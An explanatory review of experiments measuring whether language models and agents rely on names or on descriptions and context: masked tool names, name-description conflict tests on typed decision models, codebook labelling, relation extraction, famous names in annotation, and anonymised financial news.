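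Replacing get_weather with tool_07 removes both a memorised label and a brief description of what the tool does. If the score falls, the model may have lost a shortcut, or it may have lost information that it was right to use. Replacing the name with a synonym, such as current_conditions, helps to distinguish these cases because it changes the string but keeps the meaning. A drop from the original name to the synonym suggests memorisation, and a further drop from the synonym to tool_07 shows how much the name's meaning helped. If the tool's full description stays in place, it can hide both effects because the model can still use it to identify the tool.

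### Masking names and descriptions in GradleFixer

Son, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Android Build Repair*, replaced the names of an agent's tools with labels such as tool_A and masked keywords in the tools' descriptions. The agent, GradleFixer, uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to fix Android apps whose source code fails to build into a working app. Most coding agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command. GradleFixer instead has one tool that runs the build, one that runs other commands of the Gradle build system, and one that changes the Java version. The table gives the share of the 184 test failures that the agent repaired on its first attempt.

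| | Descriptions kept | Descriptions masked |
|---|---|---|
| **Names kept** | 74.0% | 63.4% |
| **Names masked** | 73.5% | 64.9% |

Masking only the tool names lowered the repair rate by half a percentage point (about one repair), while masking the descriptions lowered it by 10.6 points (about 20 repairs). With 184 failures, each rate has a standard error of over 3 points, so the effect of the descriptions is probably real and the effect of the names is too small to detect.

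In the right-hand column, where the descriptions are masked too, masking the names slightly raised the repair rate. This is more surprising, because if the names work as short descriptions, masking them should hurt most when the longer descriptions are also missing. One likely reason is that the agent can find out what a tool does by calling it. It had up to 30 model calls per failure, and a single call to the build tool returns a recognisable build log. The parameters may also have helped, if they stayed readable, because the Java tool lists the version numbers it accepts.

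With names and descriptions both masked, the agent still did better than one with an ordinary shell, which scored 54.3%, or 58.9% when its prompt explained the relevant commands. Son and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tools, which offer a few relevant actions in a simple format.

The experiment could not have revealed much memorisation of tool names, because Gemini was not trained on this benchmark and so had not learned which of the three tools tended to be right. The result suggests that names add little as descriptions when there are only three tools and the agent can try them out.

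### Anonymous names in a list of 15 tools

Wu and colleagues gave the models more tools to distinguish. They replaced the names of 15 tools with tool_00 to tool_14 and kept the descriptions and parameters. The table shows how often each model called the right tool.

| Model | Real names | Anonymous names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B, before instruction training | 73% | 47% |
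| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% |

All of these percentages are consistent with a test of 15 requests, one per tool. If so, Gemma made three mistakes with anonymous names, and the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a model with a true error rate of 18% would get all 15 right about one time in twenty.

The original names included get_weather, translate and set_alarm, which describe their tools well, so Gemma lost useful information without them. Its drop therefore does not show that it had memorised the names.

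The new names are also hard to tell apart as strings. In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues tried to redirect a model's choice by changing its internal state just before it wrote a tool's name. With descriptions in the prompt, this worked on seven models for 187 to 209 of 210 tool pairs when the names were readable, but for at most 2 pairs when they were anonymous. The change directly affects only the first piece of the name, and every anonymous name begins with the same piece. Gemma may similarly have identified the right description but written the wrong number. Nonsense names that begin differently would avoid this problem without restoring any meaning.

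### Renaming tools after training

Memorised names are a more realistic worry in *EO-Gym* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an environment in which models answer questions about satellite images with 35 specialised tools. Ma and colleagues trained a model on 7,642 worked examples that used these tools, then renamed the tools for the test. The model answered 65% of questions correctly on the first attempt with the original names and 66% with the new ones. They conclude that the model relies on what the tools do rather than on memorised strings.

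The measurement covers 1,436 questions and is precise, with 95% intervals extending only two or three points either side. But the renaming seems to have replaced only the first word of each name with a synonym. If so, get_sar_from_optical might have become fetch_sar_from_optical, which still indicates that the tool finds a radar image to match an optical one. The first word is also the least informative part of most names, because 16 of the 35 begin with "get" and another 7 with "compute". The change would barely affect a model that had memorised the rest of each name. The result therefore rules out dependence on the exact string, but not memorisation of its distinctive parts.

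Ma and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate experiment, where they withheld some tools from training. One set of tools retrieves earlier or later images of a place, with separate tools for ordinary and multispectral images. They trained a model on the tools for one image type and tested it on the tools for the other. The chance of at least one correct answer in three attempts rose from 8.7% before training to 21.1% after it. The model had learned something that carried over to tools it hadn't been trained on, although it still failed on most questions.

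Chakraborty used a stronger manipulation in the study of past requests, replacing the tools' names with opaque ones. The test apparently also masked the names wherever they appeared in a tool's documentation or a user's request. On StableToolBench, ZoE still found held-out tools more often than the router did.

This makes it unlikely that ZoE's advantage comes from recognising names, but it reveals little about how much either method relies on them. Both methods use the same text-comparison model, so masking the names could lower both scores by 20 points and leave the gap unchanged. Comparing each method's score before and after masking would show how much the names contribute. Neither method trains on the catalogue's tools, so any drop would mostly reflect the loss of a useful description.

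## Choosing between labelled options: when the name contradicts the description

A *conflict test* keeps the tools' names but attaches them to the wrong descriptions. When the name suggests one answer and the description another, the model's choice shows which it follows. Masking a tool's name, by contrast, leaves it unclear what kind of information the model has lost.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) used such a test on Laya, a small *typed decision model*. A typed decision model answers a question about a text by choosing from options that the user supplies. It gives each option a probability and writes no text. A company might use one to send customer messages to the right department. TypeSafe released Jev, the first commercial model of this kind, in September 2026, and open models such as Laya offer the same interface. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed the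 papers that appeared in the nine days after the release. Of the 27 that evaluated a model, only one had tested whether decisions stay the same when the options are renamed.

In Laya, each option has a short name and a description, where the user states the rule the model should apply. Khan and colleagues tested Laya on 951 synthetic questions of four types. The model had to choose the department for a customer message, the topic of a text, the kind of hardware failure or the sentiment.

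### Moving each name to another description

Suppose a customer writes, "You charged me twice in March." The model chooses from three options, and the conflict test pairs each option's name with the next option's description.

| Description | Original name | Name in the conflict test |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, payments and refunds | billing | delivery |
| Errors, crashes and login problems | technical | billing |
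| Late, lost or damaged parcels | delivery | technical |

The message, the question and the descriptions stay the same. The correct answer is still the option for invoices, payments and refunds, although its name is now "delivery". A model that follows the descriptions chooses that option, while one that follows the names chooses "billing", whose description now covers errors and crashes. The third option, "technical", has neither the right name nor the right description.

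Khan and colleagues report two measures. *Description accuracy* is the share of conflict questions on which the model chooses the option with the correct description. The *name-shortcut rate* is the share on which it chooses the option that now carries the correct answer's original name. As released, Laya had a description accuracy of 29.8% and a name-shortcut rate of 52.7%. It chose a different option on the remaining 17.5%.

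### Two models that deletion tests cannot tell apart

Khan and colleagues then made two versions of Laya by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on examples of the task. They trained the plain model on 2,818 synthetic examples with the usual names, and the name-randomised model on the same examples plus copies of some of them with different names. The table shows how both did on the 951 test questions.

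| | Plain model | Name-randomised model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with names and descriptions | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy without descriptions | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy with letters as names | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| Conflict: follows the name | 58.8% | 10.9% |
| Conflict: follows the description | 33.1% | 82.0% |

The models differ by at most about one percentage point in the first three rows, but they behave in opposite ways when the name contradicts the description. A researcher with only the deletion results would have no reason to suspect this.

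Redundancy explains this, as it does in the AgentSelect ablation. Both models can answer from names or descriptions alone, so deleting the descriptions or replacing the names with letters doesn't show which input they rely on more when both are present. The AgentSelect results could therefore come from a recommender that relies mostly on IDs or one that relies mostly on text.

Khan and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, and the results hint faintly at the difference between plain and name-randomised models. Deleting the descriptions lowered the scores of the four plain models by 2.5 to 3.6 points and those of the three name-randomised models by 4.5 to 7.3 points. This is the right direction, but nobody could infer from it that the models disagree on half of all conflicts. Replacing the names with letters lowered the plain models' scores by 0.2 to 1.1 points and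 the name-randomised models' scores by 1.4 to 2.1, which wrongly suggests that the name-randomised models depend slightly more on names. Differences that small may be noise. The letters test is also weak for the 270 topic questions, because their descriptions repeat the names.

The name-randomised model's 10.9% probably overstates how much it still relies on names, because it will sometimes choose the option with the familiar name by chance when it makes a mistake. When the options are named with letters, it gets 13.9% of questions wrong. If it made mistakes at that rate on every question type and spread them evenly over the wrong options, about 5% of conflict questions would count as following the name.

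### What the training examples have to contain

In some renamed copies, letters, numbers or random three-letter strings replaced the names. In others, the original names moved to different descriptions, as in the conflict test. Khan and colleagues trained further versions on only one kind of copy to find out which mattered. The version trained with neutral strings still followed the name in 51.6% of conflicts, within the range of the plain models (47.8% to 58.8%). For the version trained with moved names, the rate was 6.8%.

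A training example with a neutral name rewards the model for using the description when the name is uninformative. The plain model could already do that, as its 85.3% with letters shows. But if every meaningful name in training is accurate, following names never leads to a wrong answer, so training does nothing to discourage it. Examples with moved names do discourage it, because following the name in those examples gives the wrong answer.

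The name-randomised model may have learned to undo this particular rearrangement, because its training patterns included moving every name along by one position. Khan and colleagues therefore also assigned the names at random, excluding the training patterns, which was possible only for question types with at least four options. The name-randomised model followed the name in 2.6% of these conflicts and the plain model in 67.8%, so the improvement does not depend on having trained on the rearrangement being tested.

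The improvement carried over only partly to new types of question. Khan and colleagues trained another pair of models without any hardware-failure or sentiment questions.

| Follows the name under conflict | Plain model | Name-randomised model |
|---|---|---|
| Question types in the training data | 53.7% | 9.2% |
| New question types | 68.2% | 27.3% |

Name randomisation removed about five-sixths of the name-following on familiar question types and three-fifths on new ones.

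The model in the plain column had not trained on the hardware-failure and sentiment options, yet it followed their names in 68.2% of conflicts. The original plain model, which had trained on them, did so in about 74%. Fine-tuning on particular options therefore adds little to the preference for names. Names such as "positive" and "negative" are ordinary words, and Laya seems to rely mainly on what it had learned about them before fine-tuning. This shortcut differs from memorising which numbered tool tends to be right, because the name works partly as a one-word description, which the model follows more often than the longer one.

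### Blocking the route from the name to the decision

Khan and colleagues also examined how the name affects the decision inside the plain model. Laya places a marker in front of each option, passes the whole input through 28 layers, and then calculates each option's score from its marker. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention lets the marker collect information from other parts of the input. The researchers blocked each marker's access to its own option's name in four middle layers and changed nothing else.

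On a sample of 320 conflict questions, this lowered the name-shortcut rate from 66.9% to 16.2%. (The starting rate is above 58.8% because the sample has equal numbers of each question type.) Accuracy with the original names hardly changed, going from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking access to the description in the same layers raised the name-shortcut rate to 86.2%. So the plain model does use descriptions, but the name usually has the stronger influence.

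In the name-randomised model, blocking the description raised the rate from 11.2% to 55.9%. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model still uses names after the training, but that the training made the description strong enough to outweigh them. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because with the description blocked, the name is almost the only clue left, and any model that can use names would follow it. Blocking the name lowered the rate from 11.2% to 4.7%, which is better evidence because it means that names still had a small influence while the descriptions were available.

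These findings come from a single architecture. A language model wrote the test texts and labelled them in a separate pass, although a second language model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels. The texts were short, and the options were familiar.

Khan and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before running the experiments, and nine of the 12 they could score failed. For example, they expected the model to read names in the first third of its layers, and they expected a few components to account for most of the effect. They therefore developed their account of the model's internals largely after seeing the results. They did check this account by choosing which components to study on two question types and testing them on the other two, where blocking the name lowered the rate from 75.0% to 19.4%. The comparison between the plain and name-randomised models does not depend on the failed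 predictions.

### Earlier tests on typed decision models

Khan and colleagues built on two papers from the preceding two months. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 1,200 two-option questions about matters such as invoices and security alerts. They swapped the option names, so that "yes" had the description that normally belonged to "no", and counted how often the model switched to the other description. A model that followed the descriptions would never switch.

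When the names "yes" and "no" were exchanged, Laya switched on 76.9% of questions and Jev on 32.5%. Exchanging names also changes the request's layout, which might affect a model regardless of what the names mean. To measure this layout effect, Sun and colleagues exchanged "0" and "1" instead. Laya then switched on 6.5% of questions and Jev on 2.1%, and random strings such as "xg6a6" gave similarly low rates, so most of the effect comes from the meaning of the names. Sun and colleagues suggested randomising option names in training as a remedy, but did not test it. The later experiment with neutral strings indicates that random names alone would not be enough.

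Sun and colleagues gave Laya 683 harder questions with three to sixteen options, and replacing the usual option names with letters lowered its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. On Khan and colleagues' questions, the same change lowered the accuracy of the released versions of Laya by less than two points. Sun and colleagues treat their result as only a rough indication, because accuracy was low to begin with. Still, the difference between the two results is a reason not to generalise from a letters test on one set of questions.

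*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) compares Laya with VON, another open model. The table shows accuracy on 833 questions from three standard language-understanding tests.

| Input | Laya | VON |
|---|---|---|
| Names and descriptions | 0.849 | 0.851 |
| Names only | 0.856 | 0.510 |
| Descriptions only, with letters as names | 0.797 | 0.851 |
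| Neither | 0.569 | 0.510 |
| Names that contradict the descriptions | 0.136 | 0.851 |

VON is as accurate with names only as with no information, so it doesn't use names, whether the descriptions are present or replaced by a placeholder. A deletion test can show that a model ignores an input, but Laya can use both names and descriptions, and only the last row shows which it prioritises.

The cause was the way each model's software formats the options. Laya's software writes each option into the model's input as its name followed by its description, whereas VON's writes only the description. Azizi and colleagues swapped the formats without retraining either model. Without names in its input, Laya scored 0.807 whatever the options were called. VON's accuracy under conflict fell to 0.228 when its input included names.

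Leaving out the names lowers performance when they are informative, as the drop from 0.849 to 0.807 shows. Without them, the model also has no basis for choosing if the user writes poor descriptions.

### Language models that apply a codebook

Large language models show a similar preference when researchers use them to label texts. Political scientists define their categories in a *codebook*, and a model labelling news reports is supposed to apply those definitions. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) tested whether models do so by pairing each label with another label's definition, and the models did worse.

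*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counted what models chose instead. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, a small open language model, over ten rearrangements of each codebook.

| Texts | Original label | Reassigned definition | Another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 55.8% | 10.8% | 32.4% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 20.9% | 12.9% | 65.3% |
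| Party manifestos | 30.3% | 3.2% | 57.9% |

The rest of the answers were invalid. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models keep the original label more often, by 4.6 to 29.4 points across two models and three datasets, and did not reliably make them follow the definitions. It had a similar effect on Laya, raising the name-shortcut rate by 6.1 points.

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) concludes, more favourably, that models rely heavily on the definitions they receive, because performance dropped significantly when the researchers swapped or corrupted them. The two sets of results are compatible, since a wrong definition can change enough answers to lower a score even if models still follow the label in most cases where it conflicts with the definition.

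A clean conflict between a label's name and its description is harder to build with a long codebook than with one-sentence descriptions. In a swapped-label test on political events, *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) left the original label names in the instructions and in some definitions. A model that read such a definition closely could still answer with the old label, and the test would count this as ignoring the definition.

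### Whether a mislabelled option is a fair test

A person who saw an option called "billing" with a description about software crashes might reasonably assume that someone had mixed up the descriptions, and go by the names. The model has probably seen few inputs like this in training, so its behaviour when name and description conflict may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary requests. The results for political violence in Pakistan lend this some support, because most answers there matched neither the original label nor the reassigned definition, which looks more like a failure to handle the conflict than reliance on labels.

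Azizi and colleagues acknowledge the objection and answer it with PolicyBench, a set of synthetic customer-support requests in which the option names are accurate but only the description states the rule. The options might be "escalate" and "hold", with a description that says to escalate if the customer has a certain plan and asks for a refund. Laya chose correctly on 74.2% of these requests with the meaningful names and on 89.3% when the options were called A and B. Even an accurate name can therefore interfere with the model's use of the description.

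They also told Laya that the names were arbitrary and that the descriptions determined the answer. If Laya followed names because it took them to be the user's real intention, this instruction should have helped a lot. On PolicyBench, the instruction raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, compared with 15.1 for renaming the options. Laya may just be poor at following such instructions, so this result is weaker evidence than the comparison between meaningful names and letters.

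It is also hard to say what a conflict rate measures, a question researchers have debated for years in image recognition. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) popularised images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Neural networks often classified these images by texture, while people classified them by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that texture has an advantage in these images because it covers more of the picture and carries some information about shape. In its tests on ordinary images, which degraded one kind of information at a time, the networks lost more accuracy when shape was degraded than when texture was.

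Removal tests have a comparable weakness, since removing one cue may destroy more useful information than removing the other. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) adjusted for this by comparing images that had lost similar amounts of the information that separates categories. With this adjustment, all five networks of the kind in dispute lost more accuracy without texture than without shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues distinguish a model's preference when two cues disagree from how much its ordinary performance depends on each cue.

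By that distinction, the plain model's 58.8% is a preference, not the share of its ordinary decisions that names account for. The figure also depends on how strong the two cues are, and a familiar word may influence the model more than a single sentence does. The model might follow the descriptions more often if they were more explicit.

The preference still matters in practice because a name can stop matching its rule without anyone mislabelling an option. For example, a company may tighten its rule for "urgent" requests and rewrite the description but keep the name. Azizi and colleagues suggest a check that needs no answer key. The user asks the same question twice, changing only the option names, and any change in the probabilities means that the names affect the decision.

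## Names of people and organisations in text

Unlike an option name such as "billing", which is an ordinary word, the name of a person or company usually describes very little. But a language model may have learned a great deal about that person or company in training, and it can then answer from what it learned even when its task is to use only the text provided.

The problem is older than large language models. In *relation extraction*, a model receives a sentence that names two entities and predicts the relation between them. For "SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk", the right answer is "founded by". The names are the identifiers and the surrounding wording is the content, although a name also indicates what kind of thing it refers to.

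### Five versions of each sentence

Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, tested three models on TACRED, a dataset of 106,264 examples with 42 possible labels. They gave each model five versions of the input. The table shows how each version would look for the SpaceX sentence. It also lists each model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of actual relations that the model finds.

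| Input | SpaceX example | CNN | BERT | MTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context with names | SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.691 |
| Context with types | ORGANISATION was founded by PERSON | 0.591 | 0.686 | 0.696 |
| Context only | SUBJECT was founded by OBJECT | 0.441 | 0.570 | 0.581 |
| Names only | SpaceX, Elon Musk | 0.434 | 0.466 | 0.433 |
| Types only | ORGANISATION, PERSON | 0.295 | 0.277 | 0.304 |

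The CNN is an older kind of neural network, and MTB is the language model BERT with extra training on sentences that mention the same pair of entities. About 80% of the examples are labelled "no relation". That label earns no credit, so a model that always predicted it would score 0.

When the context is present, names add nothing beyond the entity types. BERT's score rises from 0.570 with context only to 0.686 when types are added, and to 0.683 when names are added instead. Of the examples that BERT gets right with names, it also gets 95.7% right with types. Type is legitimate information, because a pair such as an organisation and a person rules out most of the 42 labels.

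Without the context, BERT scores 0.466 from names but only 0.277 from types. Names therefore contain more information than types, though most of it is redundant when the model has the rest of the sentence. Some of this information is a fair clue, as when one sentence calls the same boy "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw", because types alone don't show that one name contains the other. Some is memorised from the training data, where "Washington" took part in only one relation, a person's state of residence, and BERT predicted that relation for a woman who was born in Washington state. The CNN did worse with names than with types, which Peng and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the names.

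They also inspected a sample of the examples that BERT got wrong only when the names were missing. In 42% of them, the remaining words expressed the relation clearly but BERT missed it, so it had been relying on the names instead of the context. In 31%, the remaining words didn't give even a human reader enough information to identify the relation, and in 27% the sentence had become ambiguous, for instance between a country and a state. The drop from 0.683 to 0.570 therefore reflects both the loss of a shortcut and the loss of information that the task requires.

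A further experiment suggests that memorised training labels are not the main reason names help models classify relations. On FewRel, a model sees one example of each of five relations it was not trained on, then assigns another sentence to one of them. BERT was right 70.1% of the time from names alone, compared with 20% for guessing. It could not have memorised which names go with these relations, so it must have used more general knowledge about the names. On biomedical sentences instead of Wikipedia ones, the names-only score fell to 31.6%, while the context-only score fell less, from 86.6% to 68.3%.

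### When names alone beat the sentence

*More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2020) reports a simpler version of the test on four datasets.

| Dataset | Measure | Names only | Text with names masked | Names and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki80 | Accuracy | 0.763 | 0.734 | 0.861 |
| Wiki-Distant | AUC | 0.173 | 0.145 | 0.222 |
| TACRED | F1 | 0.412 | 0.554 | 0.666 |
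| NYT-10 | AUC | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.349 |

AUC here is the area under the precision-recall curve. Its chance level is far below 0.5, which is the chance level for the ranking measure in the drug sections. On Wiki80 and Wiki-Distant, a model did better with only the two names than with the whole sentence around them.

The labels partly explain the Wiki-Distant result. Han and colleagues built the dataset by *distant supervision*, which takes known facts from a database and attaches them to every sentence that mentions both entities. If the database lists Bill Gates as the founder of Microsoft, then "Bill Gates retired from Microsoft" gets the label "founder". The label depends on the pair of names, not the sentence, so a model that read this sentence correctly would be marked wrong. But NYT-10 has the same kind of labels, and there the text was more useful than the names, so the labels cannot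 be the whole explanation.

The order on Wiki80 also differs between studies and changes with the amount of training data. Peng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested BERT on it too and found the reverse, with 0.810 from context only and 0.781 from names only. With 1% of Wiki80's training examples, their BERT scored 0.463 from names and 0.413 from context, presumably because a few examples are enough to learn which kinds of name go together but not how sentences express a relation.

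As a remedy, Peng and colleagues gave BERT extra training in recognising sentences that express the same relation, with 70% of the names blanked out at random. This raised the ordinary score only from 0.683 to 0.695 with the full TACRED data, but from 0.211 to 0.485 with 1% of the data.

### Knowledge that stays in the model

A one-hot code for a drug gives a model no information about the drug until the model trains on the benchmark, so researchers can control what it learns. A large language model, however, has already learned about Apple or a famous singer during *pretraining*, its initial training on a vast collection of text. BERT had some of this knowledge too, but current models have far more. An evaluator who uses a commercial model cannot retrain it without the name and can only change the input. Deleting a name from the prompt does not remove what the model has learned about that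 person or organisation, and other details in the text may be enough to trigger that knowledge.

An ablation also needs a different comparison. Researchers can put different names into the same text and see whether the model's answers change, instead of training one model with names and another without.

### Famous names in texts without the facts

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, used this method to study *annotation*, in which a language model labels texts for researchers. They took 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia articles and gave each one up to four control names. One control kept the first name, one kept the surname, one differed from the real name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated synthetic name matched to the real one by region and gender. They excluded controls that belonged to other notable people.

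In the first stage, three commercial models received each name by itself and had to say whether they knew a real person with that name. If so, they also gave the person's occupation, age bracket, country of residence and gender. In the second stage, the models labelled the same four attributes for a person in a short text. The instructions were to use only what the text contained or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer "cannot determine".

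Every text described an ordinary person, and within each group the real name and its controls appeared in identical texts. In some versions the text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others left all the attributes out, as in "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". The *shortcut rate* compares how often the model gives the celebrity's real attribute under the two kinds of name:

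$$\text{shortcut rate} = P(\text{remembered label} \mid \text{real name}) - P(\text{remembered label} \mid \text{synthetic name})$$

Subtracting the second term removes labels that the model would have assigned to anybody. The comparison with synthetic names is also necessary because Gemini and GPT classified 14% to 20% of those names as belonging to a specific known person.

| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
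|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the real name | 92.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Links a near miss to the real person | 66.0% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Shortcut rate, text contradicts the facts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut rate, facts absent: occupation | 0 | 0 | 17.0 points |
| Shortcut rate, facts absent: age | 0 | 0 | 14.9 points |
| Shortcut rate, facts absent: country | 0 | 0 | 6.8 points |

The table omits gender because first names, including the synthetic ones, usually indicate it. All three models often inferred gender from the name, famous or not.

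No model chose a remembered label when the text contradicted it, so the conflict test that exposed the small model Laya in the previous section would not have detected the shortcut in GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna uses remembered labels only when the text doesn't give the answer, as when it gave the occupation for the Sheryl Crow sentence as entertainment. Checking the labels against the facts would not reveal the problem either, because 354 of the 359 unsupported labels were true of the celebrity.

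A famous name can be evidence for a label. In a newspaper archive, a sentence about Sheryl Crow almost always concerns the singer, and a human annotator might label it the same way. But the label would still mislead a researcher who wanted to know which texts mention a person's job, and it would be false for anyone else who shares the name. The same difficulty arises in earlier work on *entity disambiguation*, the task of deciding which entity a name refers to. *Efficient Overshadowed Entity Disambiguation by Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Tasawong, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2024) treats a model's preference for the better-known bearer of a name as a shortcut to correct in training.

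Wang and Song also found no effect for figures that GPT-5.6 Luna did not recognise, but there were only 14. If the true rate were 17%, there would still be no remembered labels in 14 cases about 7% of the time. The control names are better evidence that the model has to recognise the person, since a shared first name or surname never triggered a remembered label. The occupation rate was also higher for people who attracted steady attention on Wikipedia (30.7 points) than for those with a single month of fame (7.3 points).

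The near misses do not make a text anonymous, because the models could usually name the person behind the altered spelling when asked. In the annotation task, however, the models rarely used this knowledge, and a near miss produced remembered labels in only about 1% of texts. How often they use it may depend on the prompt. With the exact names, promising a bonus for every specific label raised GPT-5.6 Luna's occupation rate from 17.0 to 29.3 points, and warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place raised it to 25.7.

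Replacing the name with a placeholder reduced the rate to zero, as did adding a reminder that the person might only share a name with a public figure. On texts whose pronouns revealed the person's gender, the placeholder raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 85.9% to 100%, but the reminder lowered it to 77.7% by making the model too cautious about gender.

A model can pass the labelling test and still be influenced by a famous name. Gemini had a shortcut rate of zero on every attribute in that test. But when Wang and Song asked it to rate someone's leadership from 1 to 10 based on a note about their hobbies, a famous name raised its average rating by 0.28 points from a baseline of 1.08. The rating task, however, had no "cannot determine" option.

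### Comparing entities by fame

Sometimes a model is given only a name and is supposed to answer from memory. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The questions covered ten numerical attributes, including the height of buildings, the population of cities and the heat of peppers. They also asked each model for the numbers themselves, which showed whether it knew enough to answer.

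The models would have done better by comparing their own numbers. Those numbers gave the right order substantially more often than the models' direct answers did, so many mistakes did not come from missing knowledge. Lehmann and colleagues identified three biases that influenced the direct answers:

- Order: models favoured the entity in a particular position in the question.
- Popularity: they favoured the better-known entity as the larger one.
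- Association: they favoured an entity whose name is close in meaning to words such as "longest", as measured by how words occur together in text.

Popular entities are often larger. Mount Everest, for example, is famous for its height. To separate knowledge from the biases of order, popularity and association, the researchers selected questions so that each bias pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the other biases and of whether the model's own numbers were right. For each bias, they then divided the model's accuracy when the bias pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one. Order had the largest effect, with a ratio of almost 2 for the smallest Qwen model. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for association.

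A model can use a name's popularity or associations to answer a question without retrieving the relevant fact. These shortcuts appear to have small effects because using them doesn't help on the selected questions. On ordinary questions, where fame and size tend to go together, they would raise the model's score.

Larger models did better mainly because they used their knowledge more selectively. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B produced more accurate numbers than some much bigger models but made worse comparisons. Models with 32 billion parameters tended to follow their own numbers when those were accurate and far apart, and to fall back on the three biases when the numbers were unreliable. Smaller models made little or no such distinction. For the smallest, a simple formula based on the biases predicted the answers better than the model's own numbers did.

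Letting the Qwen models reason in writing before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their answers still did not always match their numbers. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the written reasoning, and in many cases the model seemed to settle on an answer before producing figures to support it. All the models in the study are small by current standards, so the biases may differ considerably in size in the best models of 2026.

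### Removing company names from financial news

Names cause a more expensive problem in finance, where researchers test trading strategies on past news. A language model may have learned in pretraining what happened next. This *look-ahead bias* would make a strategy appear more profitable than it could be in practice.

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tried to measure look-ahead bias by removing the company's name from headlines. GPT-3.5 judged whether a headline was good or bad for a company's shares, and a simulated strategy bought or sold them for a day accordingly. In a second version, a program replaced the company's name, its abbreviations and the names of up to 20 of its products with "Blahblahblah". The table gives the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

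| Headlines | Names kept | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web, within GPT-3.5's training period | 25.08 | 30.97 |
| Thomson Reuters, within the training period | 10.74 | 13.84 |
| Collected from the web, after the training period | 16.32 | 11.09 |
| Thomson Reuters, after the training period | 6.07 | 12.23 |

If the model had profited from remembering what happened, removing the names should have lowered returns within the training period. Returns rose instead, although only the Thomson Reuters difference was significant at the 5% level. (The means differ by 3.10, but the paper's text gives 4.37, which is the difference between the standard deviations.) Glasserman and Lin conclude that look-ahead bias was smaller than what they call the *distraction effect*, in which general knowledge about a company interferes with how the model reads a headline. For example, GPT-3.5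 classified a headline about Facebook's privacy policy as good news with the name and bad news without it. The shares fell the next day but rose by more than 25% over the rest of the quarter.

This conclusion depends on how well the replacement hid the company. In one altered headline, "Halo Infinite" will not appear alongside the new Blahblahblah, which is easy to recognise as Microsoft's Xbox. If GPT-3.5 still identified many of the companies, the anonymous version would contain look-ahead bias too, and the comparison would understate that bias.

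### How often models identify the company anyway

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) later tested identification directly in *The Memorization Problem*, using chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. They removed names, numbers, places and dates by *entity neutering*, Engelberg and colleagues' method of using a language model to strip out identifying details. They then asked GPT-4o to name the company, the quarter and the year.

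GPT-4o identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft in 100% of their calls, and the rate was above 85% for each of the seven largest American technology companies in the test. For Apple, it also gave the right quarter and year 93.2% of the time. These companies are among the most discussed, so the rates are probably much lower for a typical firm. But it also identified a call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen from the first quarter of 2018. The masked text still mentioned design centres, a retail division and a recent change in the tax laws, which narrow down the company and the date.

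In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested a broader group of companies, those in the S&P 500 share index. They masked company names, people, dates and price movements in 400 sets of news and asked models to pick the right company from four. The three wrong options were companies in the same sector, with similar size and amounts of news coverage. Commercial decision models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company usually receives. Laya scored 32%, which is too close to the baseline to show that it recognised anything.

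Choosing from four options is much easier than naming a company unaided, so these rates are not comparable with GPT-4o's. If the commercial models did no better than the baseline on companies they failed to recognise, they recognised about 47% to 64% of the companies. If the wrong options had been randomly chosen companies, a guess based on news coverage alone would have scored 36%, and some of that score would have been mistaken for recognition.

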